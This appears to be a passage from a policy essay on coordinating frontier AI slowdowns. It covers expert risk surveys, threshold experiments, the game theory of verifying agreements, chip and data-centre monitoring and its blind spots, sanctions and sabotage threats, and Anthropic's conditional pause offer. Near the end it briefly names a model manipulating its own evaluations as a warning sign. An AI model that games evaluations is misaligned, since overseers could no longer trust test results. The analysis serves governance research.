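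In practice the four are hard to tell apart. A company that would lose revenue under a cap has a motive to call the danger exaggerated, and outsiders cannot observe what it really believes. Interests are also hard to separate from knowledge. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that users of its Claude models whose jobs were more exposed to AI worried more about displacement. Those workers have more to lose, but they have probably also seen more of what the models can do.

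### How far evidence can go

Some disputes about AI do get settled. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, though by less, and so did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

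That kind of scoring works for the speed of progress because the answer is known within a year or two, but it doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened. People also learn only from evidence they accept. The British policy institute Chatham House points out that private companies still control most technical evaluations of AI models, which limits independent checking, while trust in scientific institutions has fallen across democracies. A test result from a developer's own laboratory may persuade an engineer but not a sceptical legislator.

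### What 272 experts estimated

The broadest recent attempt to measure expert opinion is a Delphi study, in which specialists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 AI experts in 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks in their own areas, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

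For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, organisations and governments would carry on as they are and add no further AI-specific protections. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

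| Risk | Average chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. In a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective protections, their figures fell to 7% for racing and 12% for dangerous capabilities, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or above.

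A financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe here, so a 21.5% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 21.5% chance of extinction. The risks overlap, so their percentages can't be added up. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may lean towards worry, because some experts nominated themselves, all of them rated their own specialities, and domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths.

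The experts agreed far more about who should act. For nearly all the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings. Users and the affected public were rated the most vulnerable, with only minimal to moderate responsibility. So the actors whom experts expect to reduce the danger are not the ones most exposed to it. These unequal shares are the third source of conflict, and better estimates of the danger won't remove it.

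The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is, especially from risks with no track record, such as misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals). They also disagreed about who is moderately vulnerable or moderately responsible, but agreed much more about who is at the extremes. They had no common priority either. When each named three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. A campaign about any single danger would therefore start with at most about a quarter of these experts counting it among their main concerns.

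Saeri and colleagues treat disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical and disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. For example, better data could show how exposed the companies that supply computing power are to harm from interacting AI agents. But more surveys won't settle whether those companies should be held responsible for that harm, because that depends on how much blame a distant contributor deserves.

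### Insiders, forecasters and the public

Employees of a frontier developer expect much faster change than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff and 5% of US workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, polled in August 2026. When the researchers fed the answers into an economic model, the median adult's beliefs implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's implied 17.1%.

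Among both staff and the public, however, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow from it. If so, experience with AI should narrow the gap. But the staff all work for one company with a stake in fast progress, and a survey like this can't separate their knowledge from their hopes.

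Outside forecasters expect later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts that panellists made between 20 April and 11 May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who held the median expert's views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A ten-year negotiation could look quite sensible to that person, though it would look useless to many of Anthropic's staff.

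The same panel shows how opinion moved over nine months. On a scale of technological impact where 8 stands for something like electricity and 9 for something like agriculture, these were the average expectations for AI in 2040:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 over nine months, while the gap between these experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

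People can expect AI to have a large impact without fearing it. In the institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Americans' views also differ by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

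Distrust of the companies is much more widespread. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports on a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 15% trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use the technology and 43% trusted independent experts. More than 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulation, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. That 11-point gap is much smaller than the 24-point gap between the parties on whether the risks are very serious. This is useful for anyone designing a measure, because voters who disagree about the danger can still agree that companies shouldn't be left to judge it alone.

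### How an unknown danger point undermines cooperation

Uncertainty can also stop people with the same beliefs and interests from cooperating. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups cooperated to avoid a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was, but cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain of its location. Uncertainty about how bad it would be to cross the threshold made little difference.

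Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how the amount of uncertainty affects cooperation. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a random number from a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

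Suppose the group is on course to reach the top of the range, where it is completely safe, and one player thinks about keeping back an expensive chip. That saves €0.95, the price of the chip minus the €0.05 it would have returned. If the range is *W* chips wide, it also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/*W*, at an expected cost to that player of €15/*W*. Contributing is worthwhile for the player only if

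15/*W* > 0.95, or *W* < 15.8.

For the group, the last chip is always well worth its cost because it protects ten people, but each player weighs only their own €15. The players face a coordination problem if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips and a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider. This switch resembles the one at *q* = 1/6 in the two-developer example.

| Threshold | Protection one expensive chip buys its giver | Result in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
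|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15 if it is the last one needed | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | Four were completely safe, six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | One cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

With the average threshold held at 150, most groups succeeded when the range was ten chips wide, but none did when it was twenty. Students in the failing groups gave more than the zero that theory predicts, but not enough. Talking beforehand didn't prevent these failures, and the students used their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

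Later work qualifies this. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. So a vague warning of a danger point is better than none, even if it isn't enough.

Similarly, nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would escape human control. A developer told that the dangerous level lies somewhere in a wide range can reason, like the students, that one more training run probably won't cross it. The experiments suggest that research on where the danger begins could promote cooperation more than research on how bad it would be.

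The comparison is loose in several ways, though, and they don't all point in the same direction:

- The students knew the odds. AI developers, officials and voters disagree about the odds, and some think there is no threshold at all. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed evidence on this: in some experiments groups did worse when they didn't know the probabilities, and in others it made no significant difference.
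- In the game a generous player could make up for a stingy one. In AI, one developer might cross the line alone, however careful the rest are.
- The students gained nothing from crossing the threshold beyond the chips they saved. A developer who gets close to the dangerous level without crossing it may win a very large market.
- The stakes were €15. The dividing line is the loss divided by €0.95, so a loss of €95 would move it to 100 chips, and theory would then allow cooperation even in the widest range. People who think AI could kill everyone may be on the cooperative side of the line despite great uncertainty.

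Two developers who are equally unsure where the danger begins can still end up on opposite sides of the line if they disagree about how much they would lose. The experiments didn't test this case, because all the students faced the same loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that early-warning signals will solve the climate problem, since such signals can be wrong and tend to come late. Tests for dangerous AI abilities have the same weaknesses. Where uncertainty stays large, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

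### What each group wants from the rules

Frontier developers mostly want rules that bind their rivals too. Amodei's plan for legal speed limits and Altman's remark that pacing is in everyone's interest are consistent with this. But Chatham House notes that companies have commercial reasons to resist transparency requirements, limits on capability and outside checks, because their market rewards secrecy and speed.

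In a July 2024 open letter, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued that open-weight models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and would be safer because more people could examine them. A licence that required developers to be able to recall their models would rule out open-weight releases, since nobody can recall copies that strangers have already downloaded. To open-weight developers, a safety rule written with the help of closed companies can look like a way of removing competition, and critics of company-led pacing have a similar suspicion.

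Workers' fears are more immediate. Anthropic (2026) reported that 64% of Americans in its late-2025 poll feared job losses from AI, the most common fear in every state. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy but not employment. Workers might support a slower pace because it would give them more time to adjust, even if they don't fear a takeover. But a model that passes every safety test can still replace its users, and labour law or compensation would help workers with that worry more than evaluators would.

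National-security officials tend to judge a rule by its effect on rivals. Hegseth's January strategy called for American dominance in military AI. According to Chatham House, the Chinese government cannot accept checks that would give third parties access to confidential model weights and training methods. Officials in either country could believe every warning about AI and still reject foreign inspectors.

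Researchers who study the harms AI already causes often object to the emphasis on future catastrophe. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. They said the concern should be exploitative practices by the companies building AI now, and asked for regulation that enforces transparency, including disclosure of training data. This is mainly a conflict over values and priorities, because stronger evidence of a distant danger wouldn't answer their complaint that people are being harmed today.

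Governments of poorer countries mostly want access to AI. Few of these countries have frontier developers, and Chatham House finds that many put infrastructure, training data and computing power ahead of writing independent rules. They could see a global slowdown as a decision by rich countries to delay poorer countries' share of the benefits. Poorer countries are also nearly absent from the expert surveys. Of the 211 Delphi participants whose region Saeri and colleagues list, two were in Africa and three in Latin America or the Caribbean.

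These groups don't need a common theory of the danger in order to support a common measure. Suppose a law required frontier developers to let independent experts test each major new model before release, and to report the results and any serious incidents to a public body. Each group could have its own reason to accept:

| Group | Possible reason to support testing and reporting |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Rivals carry the same burden, and careful companies can prove that they are careful |
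| Open-weight developers | They can still release weights, and a high capability bar exempts smaller models |
| Workers | They get earlier notice of which tasks new models can do |
| National-security officials | They learn about cyber and weapons abilities before adversaries can use them |
| Researchers on present harms | Companies have to document bias, data sources and failures |
| Poorer countries | They can use the results of tests they couldn't afford to run |

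These are inferences from the groups' aims, and none of the groups has endorsed this exact package. Its advantage is that most of them would give up little, but a low cost isn't enough by itself. In the opening calculation, all four opponents still refuse a weaker measure that halves both the cost and the protection, but they accept one that halves the protection and cuts the cost by three quarters.

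The groups would disagree about the law's details. Present-harm researchers want the reports published, while security officials would want to classify anything about weapons. A public summary with a confidential annex might satisfy both. Workers would want tests of how well a model does their jobs, but a developer may regard the results as commercial information. Each addition brings in one group but increases the burden on another, until the law is no longer easy to support.

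## Checking compliance and punishing defection

A group that accepts a testing law or a speed limit may still break it later if it expects nobody to notice in time. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. How fast it must work depends on how much a cheater gains before the others respond and how much it loses afterwards, so it doesn't have to catch every breach immediately.

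### How late detection can come

The two developers in the prisoner's dilemma now choose again every month. Each month, mutual restraint gives each developer *c* (here 5), and mutual racing after the agreement collapses gives each *d* (here 0). A developer that secretly races alone gets *g* (here 7) a month until its rival discovers the defection after *k* months and then races for good. A payoff one month away is worth a fraction *δ*, the discount factor, of the same payoff today.

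A developer that always keeps the agreement gets *c* every month, which is worth *c*/(1 − *δ*) today. A cheat gets *g* for *k* months and *d* from then on, which is worth

[*g*(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + *dδ*ᵏ]/(1 − *δ*).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*g* − *c*)/(*g* − *d*).

If this holds for both developers, the agreement can last without a court or police to enforce it. In the example the right-hand side is 2/7, or about 0.29. With a monthly *δ* of 0.9, the condition holds as long as detection takes no more than 11 months, since 0.9¹¹ is 0.31 and 0.9¹² is 0.28. With a *δ* of 0.7, the limit is 3 months.

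Impatience can make *δ* low, but in an AI race a bigger reason is the chance that the race will end. A 10% chance each month that somebody wins decisively limits *δ* to at most 0.9, and a 30% chance limits it to at most 0.7. Inspectors who are fast enough for a slow race could therefore be too slow for one that both sides expect to end within months. Even 3 months is optimistic if cheating raises the cheater's chance of winning, because *g* should then include part of the final prize.

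The delay *k* also includes the time between an inspector first noticing something odd and the rival responding, which may be long. Officials have to believe the finding, agree on what it means and restart a halted programme. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In any capital, people who have worked for years on an agreement have a motive to doubt that it has been broken.

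The rival must also want to carry out the punishment, which is to join the race itself. It would in a prisoner's dilemma, but a developer that believes it is playing chicken would rather let the cheat go ahead, and a cheat that knows this has little to fear. The threat to race becomes less credible as the danger of adding a second racer increases.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

A pause on capability research doesn't stop companies from installing more chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an agreement to pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, with compute still doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its lag, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and this source disappears as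 the gap closes. After a year in which both countries complied, the follower would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

Gan treats detection as random. If there are *m* findings per month on average, and a response would still help for *w* months, the chance of missing a breach is exp(−*mw*). Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2, and an open race 1. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of a miss is at most (2.5 − 1)/(3.2 − 1), or about 68%, which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.

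So monitoring that catches only 32% of breaches can deter a country that calculates in this way. But a country that miscalculates and tries anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Monitoring has to be affordable as well. In Gan's example it costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This caps *m* at 0.056, so the agreement needs a response window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's shrinking catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. Other assumptions move the date a long way:

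| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the direction of change matters more than the exact dates. Detecting defection within a year could be adequate on the first day of a pause, but a year later even ten months could be too slow.

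He also runs a version in which an immediate race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to keep waiting even if it discovered a breach, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the risk enough to make the threat of a return to racing credible, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. This is another form of the chicken problem, and it is a reason not to rely on that threat as the only punishment.

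### What inspection gives away

Rival states seldom let inspectors look at everything, even though faster detection helps so much. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, an arms-control deal is viable only if inspection gives the monitoring side a good enough chance of detecting cheating without also giving it too large a military advantage. When inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much, no deal is viable, even though both states would save money by not arming.

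According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments never became confident that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which each navy could count through espionage. Most Cold War arms agreements likewise covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

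The trade-off also shows up in the two-developer example. Suppose an inspecting developer learns so much about its rival's training methods that its payoff from cheating rises from 7 to 9. The bound then rises from 2/7 to 4/9. The longest safe delay falls from 11 months to 7, or from 3 months to 2 when *δ* is 0.7, so the inspected developer has to watch its inspector more closely.

How bad the trade-off is depends on what the inspectors examine:

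- **Model weights** are the hardest case, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the model. An inspector who can read them to check what a company trained can also steal it.
- **Data centres** are easier, at least from outside. Satellites already show the large ones, so admitting that they exist costs little. A tour reveals more, such as where the power and cooling systems are vulnerable.
- **Training methods** are valuable even without the weights. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Inspections that leaked the leader's methods would work in the other direction and shorten the time they were supposed to protect. Gan's monitoring cost leaves this out.

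A ceiling on the number of chips in large facilities is easier for rival states to verify than Larsen and Dean's cap on the share of compute spent on research. An auditor of the research cap has to know what the chips are doing. An American company might show that to an American auditor it trusts, but showing it to a Chinese auditor would be much harder.

### The main methods

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. The 2024 proposal by Wasil and colleagues relies on inspections, satellites, electricity records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The 2025 proposals by Harack and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues add devices, placed on or beside the chips, that check what the chips compute.

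| Method | What it observes | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where new AI chips go after they leave the factory | Chips sold before tracking began or stolen on the way | Location checks exist, but no worldwide registry |
| Data-centre inspection | Chips present, power use, network traffic, declared training runs | Sites that nobody declared | Inspectors could visit soon, but rival states have not agreed on access |
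| On-chip mechanisms | How much a chip computes and whether it has permission | Older chips without the mechanism | Not ready for a treaty |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowing | Secret projects and what they are for | Small teams, and people afraid to talk | Usable now where staff can speak freely |
| Intelligence | Large sites, unusual electricity use, communications | Small or disguised sites | States use it already, though outsiders know little about how well it works |

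Chips are easier to track because their supply chain is unusually narrow. One company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips need, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every new AI chip is feasible today, and that in the worst case states could halt production. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built technology to verify where its chips are, and notes that a US House committee passed a Chip Security Act in March 2026.

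Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't show which building the chip is in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

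Inside a declared data centre, inspectors can combine tamper-proof cameras with measurements of power and network traffic. They can also rerun part of a declared training job and compare the results. If they remain unsure, the operator can switch the chips off, which is simple to check but expensive. On-chip mechanisms should make such shutdowns rarer and reduce how much of the company's work inspectors need to see. These tools are the best suited to easing the trade-off between transparency and security, but they are among the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering, cryptographic proof that training followed the rules, and privacy-preserving verification do not yet exist "at governance grade".

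Interviews matter most for limits on research, which can leave few physical traces. A new training method may begin as an idea and some small experiments, so the people working on it may be the best source of evidence that it exists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check compliance with such limits and acknowledges that this kind of work could also help people evade them.

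### Cheaper training and smaller sites

All this becomes harder if dangerous AI needs fewer chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires, better hardware fits more compute into a smaller building, and new training methods let developers split a training run across distant sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden facilities would fail first. The table gives sizes in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, and its last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 29 days.

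| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider can see | Training compute in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site that would be difficult to hide | 10²⁶ operations |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big water chillers on a fairly small building | 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Something that fits in a 12-metre container | 10²³ |

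Satellite images work well for finding data centres with at least about 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier of satellite images, built by Joshua Clymer, that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

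Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt by treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By the table's arithmetic, 1,000 chips could break that ban in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds for regulation as low as 10²¹, which a single chip could reach in a month. A threshold of 10²⁷ is much easier to police, since 100,000 chips would need 290 days to reach it, but it would permit far more powerful models.

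The problem gets worse over time. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in a little over three years. Scholefield and colleagues report that one treaty proposal would have states review its threshold annually, while other researchers want revisions every couple of months. Lowering the threshold also brings more sites under the rules. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW.

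One reply to this objection is that if states track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, so they need to find only the chips hidden before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a falling threshold to weaken chip tracking much less than it weakens satellite detection. States could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper, although such a restriction would be among the hardest to verify.

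Another reply is that a hidden site matters only if it is fast enough. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would take a long time to overtake a rival that could restart with hundreds of thousands. This reply works well for a government worried about losing a race but poorly for one worried about catastrophe, because a dangerous model is still dangerous if it is built second.

The 10,000-chip figure could be too pessimistic. It comes from one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out ordinary consumer chips, which could make the real problem harder.

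### Sanctions, chips and sabotage

A penalty can make up for slow detection. Suppose a cheat, once caught, suffers sanctions worth 5 a month on top of the return to racing. In the two-developer example, *d* falls from 0 to −5 and the bound falls from 2/7 to 1/6. Detection can then take 17 months instead of 11, or 5 instead of 3 when *δ* is 0.7. Withdrawing a benefit worth 5 a month has the same effect, because a cheat keeps the benefit only until caught.

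The best-developed precedent for economic penalties is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Shlomit Wagman, who chaired its risk group, recommends it as a model in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026). In the system she describes, independent experts would assess companies and states, compliance would bring market access, and non-compliance would become steadily more expensive. She considers nuclear arms control a worse model because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world.

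FATF's standards have measurable economic effects. *No Country for Dirty Money* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) estimates them using the staggered timing of FATF's country evaluations. Stricter policies reduced trade between pairs of countries by 4% on average, though by much less where the partners' policies became more alike, and raised foreign direct investment by 8%. A finance ministry would notice effects of that size, but they are unlikely to persuade a government to comply with AI limits if it thinks superintelligence would settle the balance of power.

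A body like FATF also probably cannot punish the states that matter most. AML Intelligence (2025) notes that critics often accuse FATF of being politically influenced, including by being unwilling to list or expel certain countries. The American think tank FDD (2019) argued that China did poorly enough in FATF's own evaluation to make a plausible case for placing it in FATF's follow-up process. A penalty that falls on small countries and spares large ones would do little for an AI agreement whose two main parties are the United States and China.

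Cutting off a country's chip supply impedes its AI development more directly, but only if the country depends on those chips. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump announced that American firms could sell high-end chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of them. A government that restricts its own imports reduces the harm a later cut-off could do. And a supplier that withholds all its chips from the start cannot punish later cheating by cutting them off.

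Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a mutual pacing deal. They also argue that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the self-enforcement condition, such a deal gives China a low *c*, so its compliance would depend mostly on penalties.

The harshest option is to threaten to sabotage a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the standoff this creates mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If each power can disable the other's data centres, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks, neither can expect to complete a bid for dominance. Such a threat needs no treaty, and it can stop a breakout instead of only penalising it. It might also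 work where the threat to resume racing isn't credible, because sabotage doesn't add a second developer to the race.

*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this would be "a profoundly uneasy balance" that could escalate into a hot war. It argues instead for a treaty that takes effect only when models come close to posing a global threat. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends heavily on the risk of escalation. As a rough illustration, suppose a state would lose 50 from a rival's breakout and 200 from a war, and an attack has an even chance of stopping the breakout. Attacking then reduces the state's expected loss only if the chance of starting a war is below 12.5%.

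The threat of sabotage also makes verification harder. A state that expects attacks on its data centres has good reason to hide, bury or disperse them, and to keep foreign inspectors away from the cooling plant. The threat works best against large, visible sites, so, like satellite detection, it becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. A false alarm would do far more harm if it led to sabotage than if it led to sanctions, which a government can lift.

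### A pact without trust

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a proposed pact between Washington and Beijing. The two governments would not need to agree about privacy, censorship or military AI. They could limit the pact to catastrophic dangers, since neither would benefit from losing control of an AI system. They would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development must slow or stop when capabilities approach a dangerous level faster than safeguards improve. Because perfect verification is impossible, the pact would aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that compliance is rational.

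The claim about trust holds up in theory, because the self-enforcement condition requires only that *k* is short enough and *d* low enough, not that either side thinks well of the other. That condition is already more demanding than an idea the United States has suggested. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* describes that idea as asking American and Chinese AI labs to "police themselves" and share information. An agreed trigger could also help with the uncertain threshold that undid cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, because two governments can pick a line and treat it as the threshold.

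That works only if both sides can tell when someone has crossed the line, and some of Wagman's warning signs are much harder to detect than others. Outsiders can partly observe an unusual increase in compute, but not the share of AI research done by AI systems on their own, a model's attempts to manipulate its evaluations, or development practices that leave people less able to see what the model is doing. To check those, one side has to look inside the other's companies, where Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is most severe. Wagman accepts that evaluators embedded in companies cannot by themselves reassure a rival state.

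The parties would also argue about whether capabilities are outrunning safeguards, and every week of argument adds to *k*. FATF's evaluations come in rounds, which suits banking rules that change slowly, but the parties in the two-developer example have between 3 and 11 months.

The brakes would also come on at an awkward time, when AI was already doing much of the work of AI research and each side most expected the race to end soon. That expectation lowers *δ*, and a secret programme would advance faster than it could today. Gan's results support starting earlier, while a cheater would still need a long time to catch up and the other side would have time to respond.

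A narrower first version could use only the growth of compute at large data centres as its trigger. Both governments could check much of that growth with satellites, electricity data and chip records, without seeing any weights or training methods. This version would miss a developer that automated its research on chips it already had.

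## Agreements between AI companies

Frontier developers could slow down without an agreement between the US and Chinese governments. In 2026 the heads of several companies said they wanted to slow down, and by December Anthropic had delayed its next model on its own. The year's events are the best evidence so far of how much companies will do without a law that binds them all.

### From a conditional offer to a six-week delay

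In June the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement. It ended by saying that Anthropic expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The conditions were demanding because several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check on the others. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

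None of this existed, so the offer did not commit Anthropic to anything in June. Anthropic's reason for not going first was that pausing alone would change which company led without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

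The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Employees can't commit their employers, so the statement didn't promise a slowdown, but it showed managers that a slowdown would have supporters among the people who would have to carry it out. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his parting message as a dire warning about the threat to humanity, and reports that the executives changed their tone in the days after it.

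The embedded evaluators were the only unconditional promise in Amodei's essay of 12 September. Shared limits on the rate of progress depended on other companies and on government help. Amodei also wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, because slowing further would let the Chinese projects pull ahead. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026, he wrote, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

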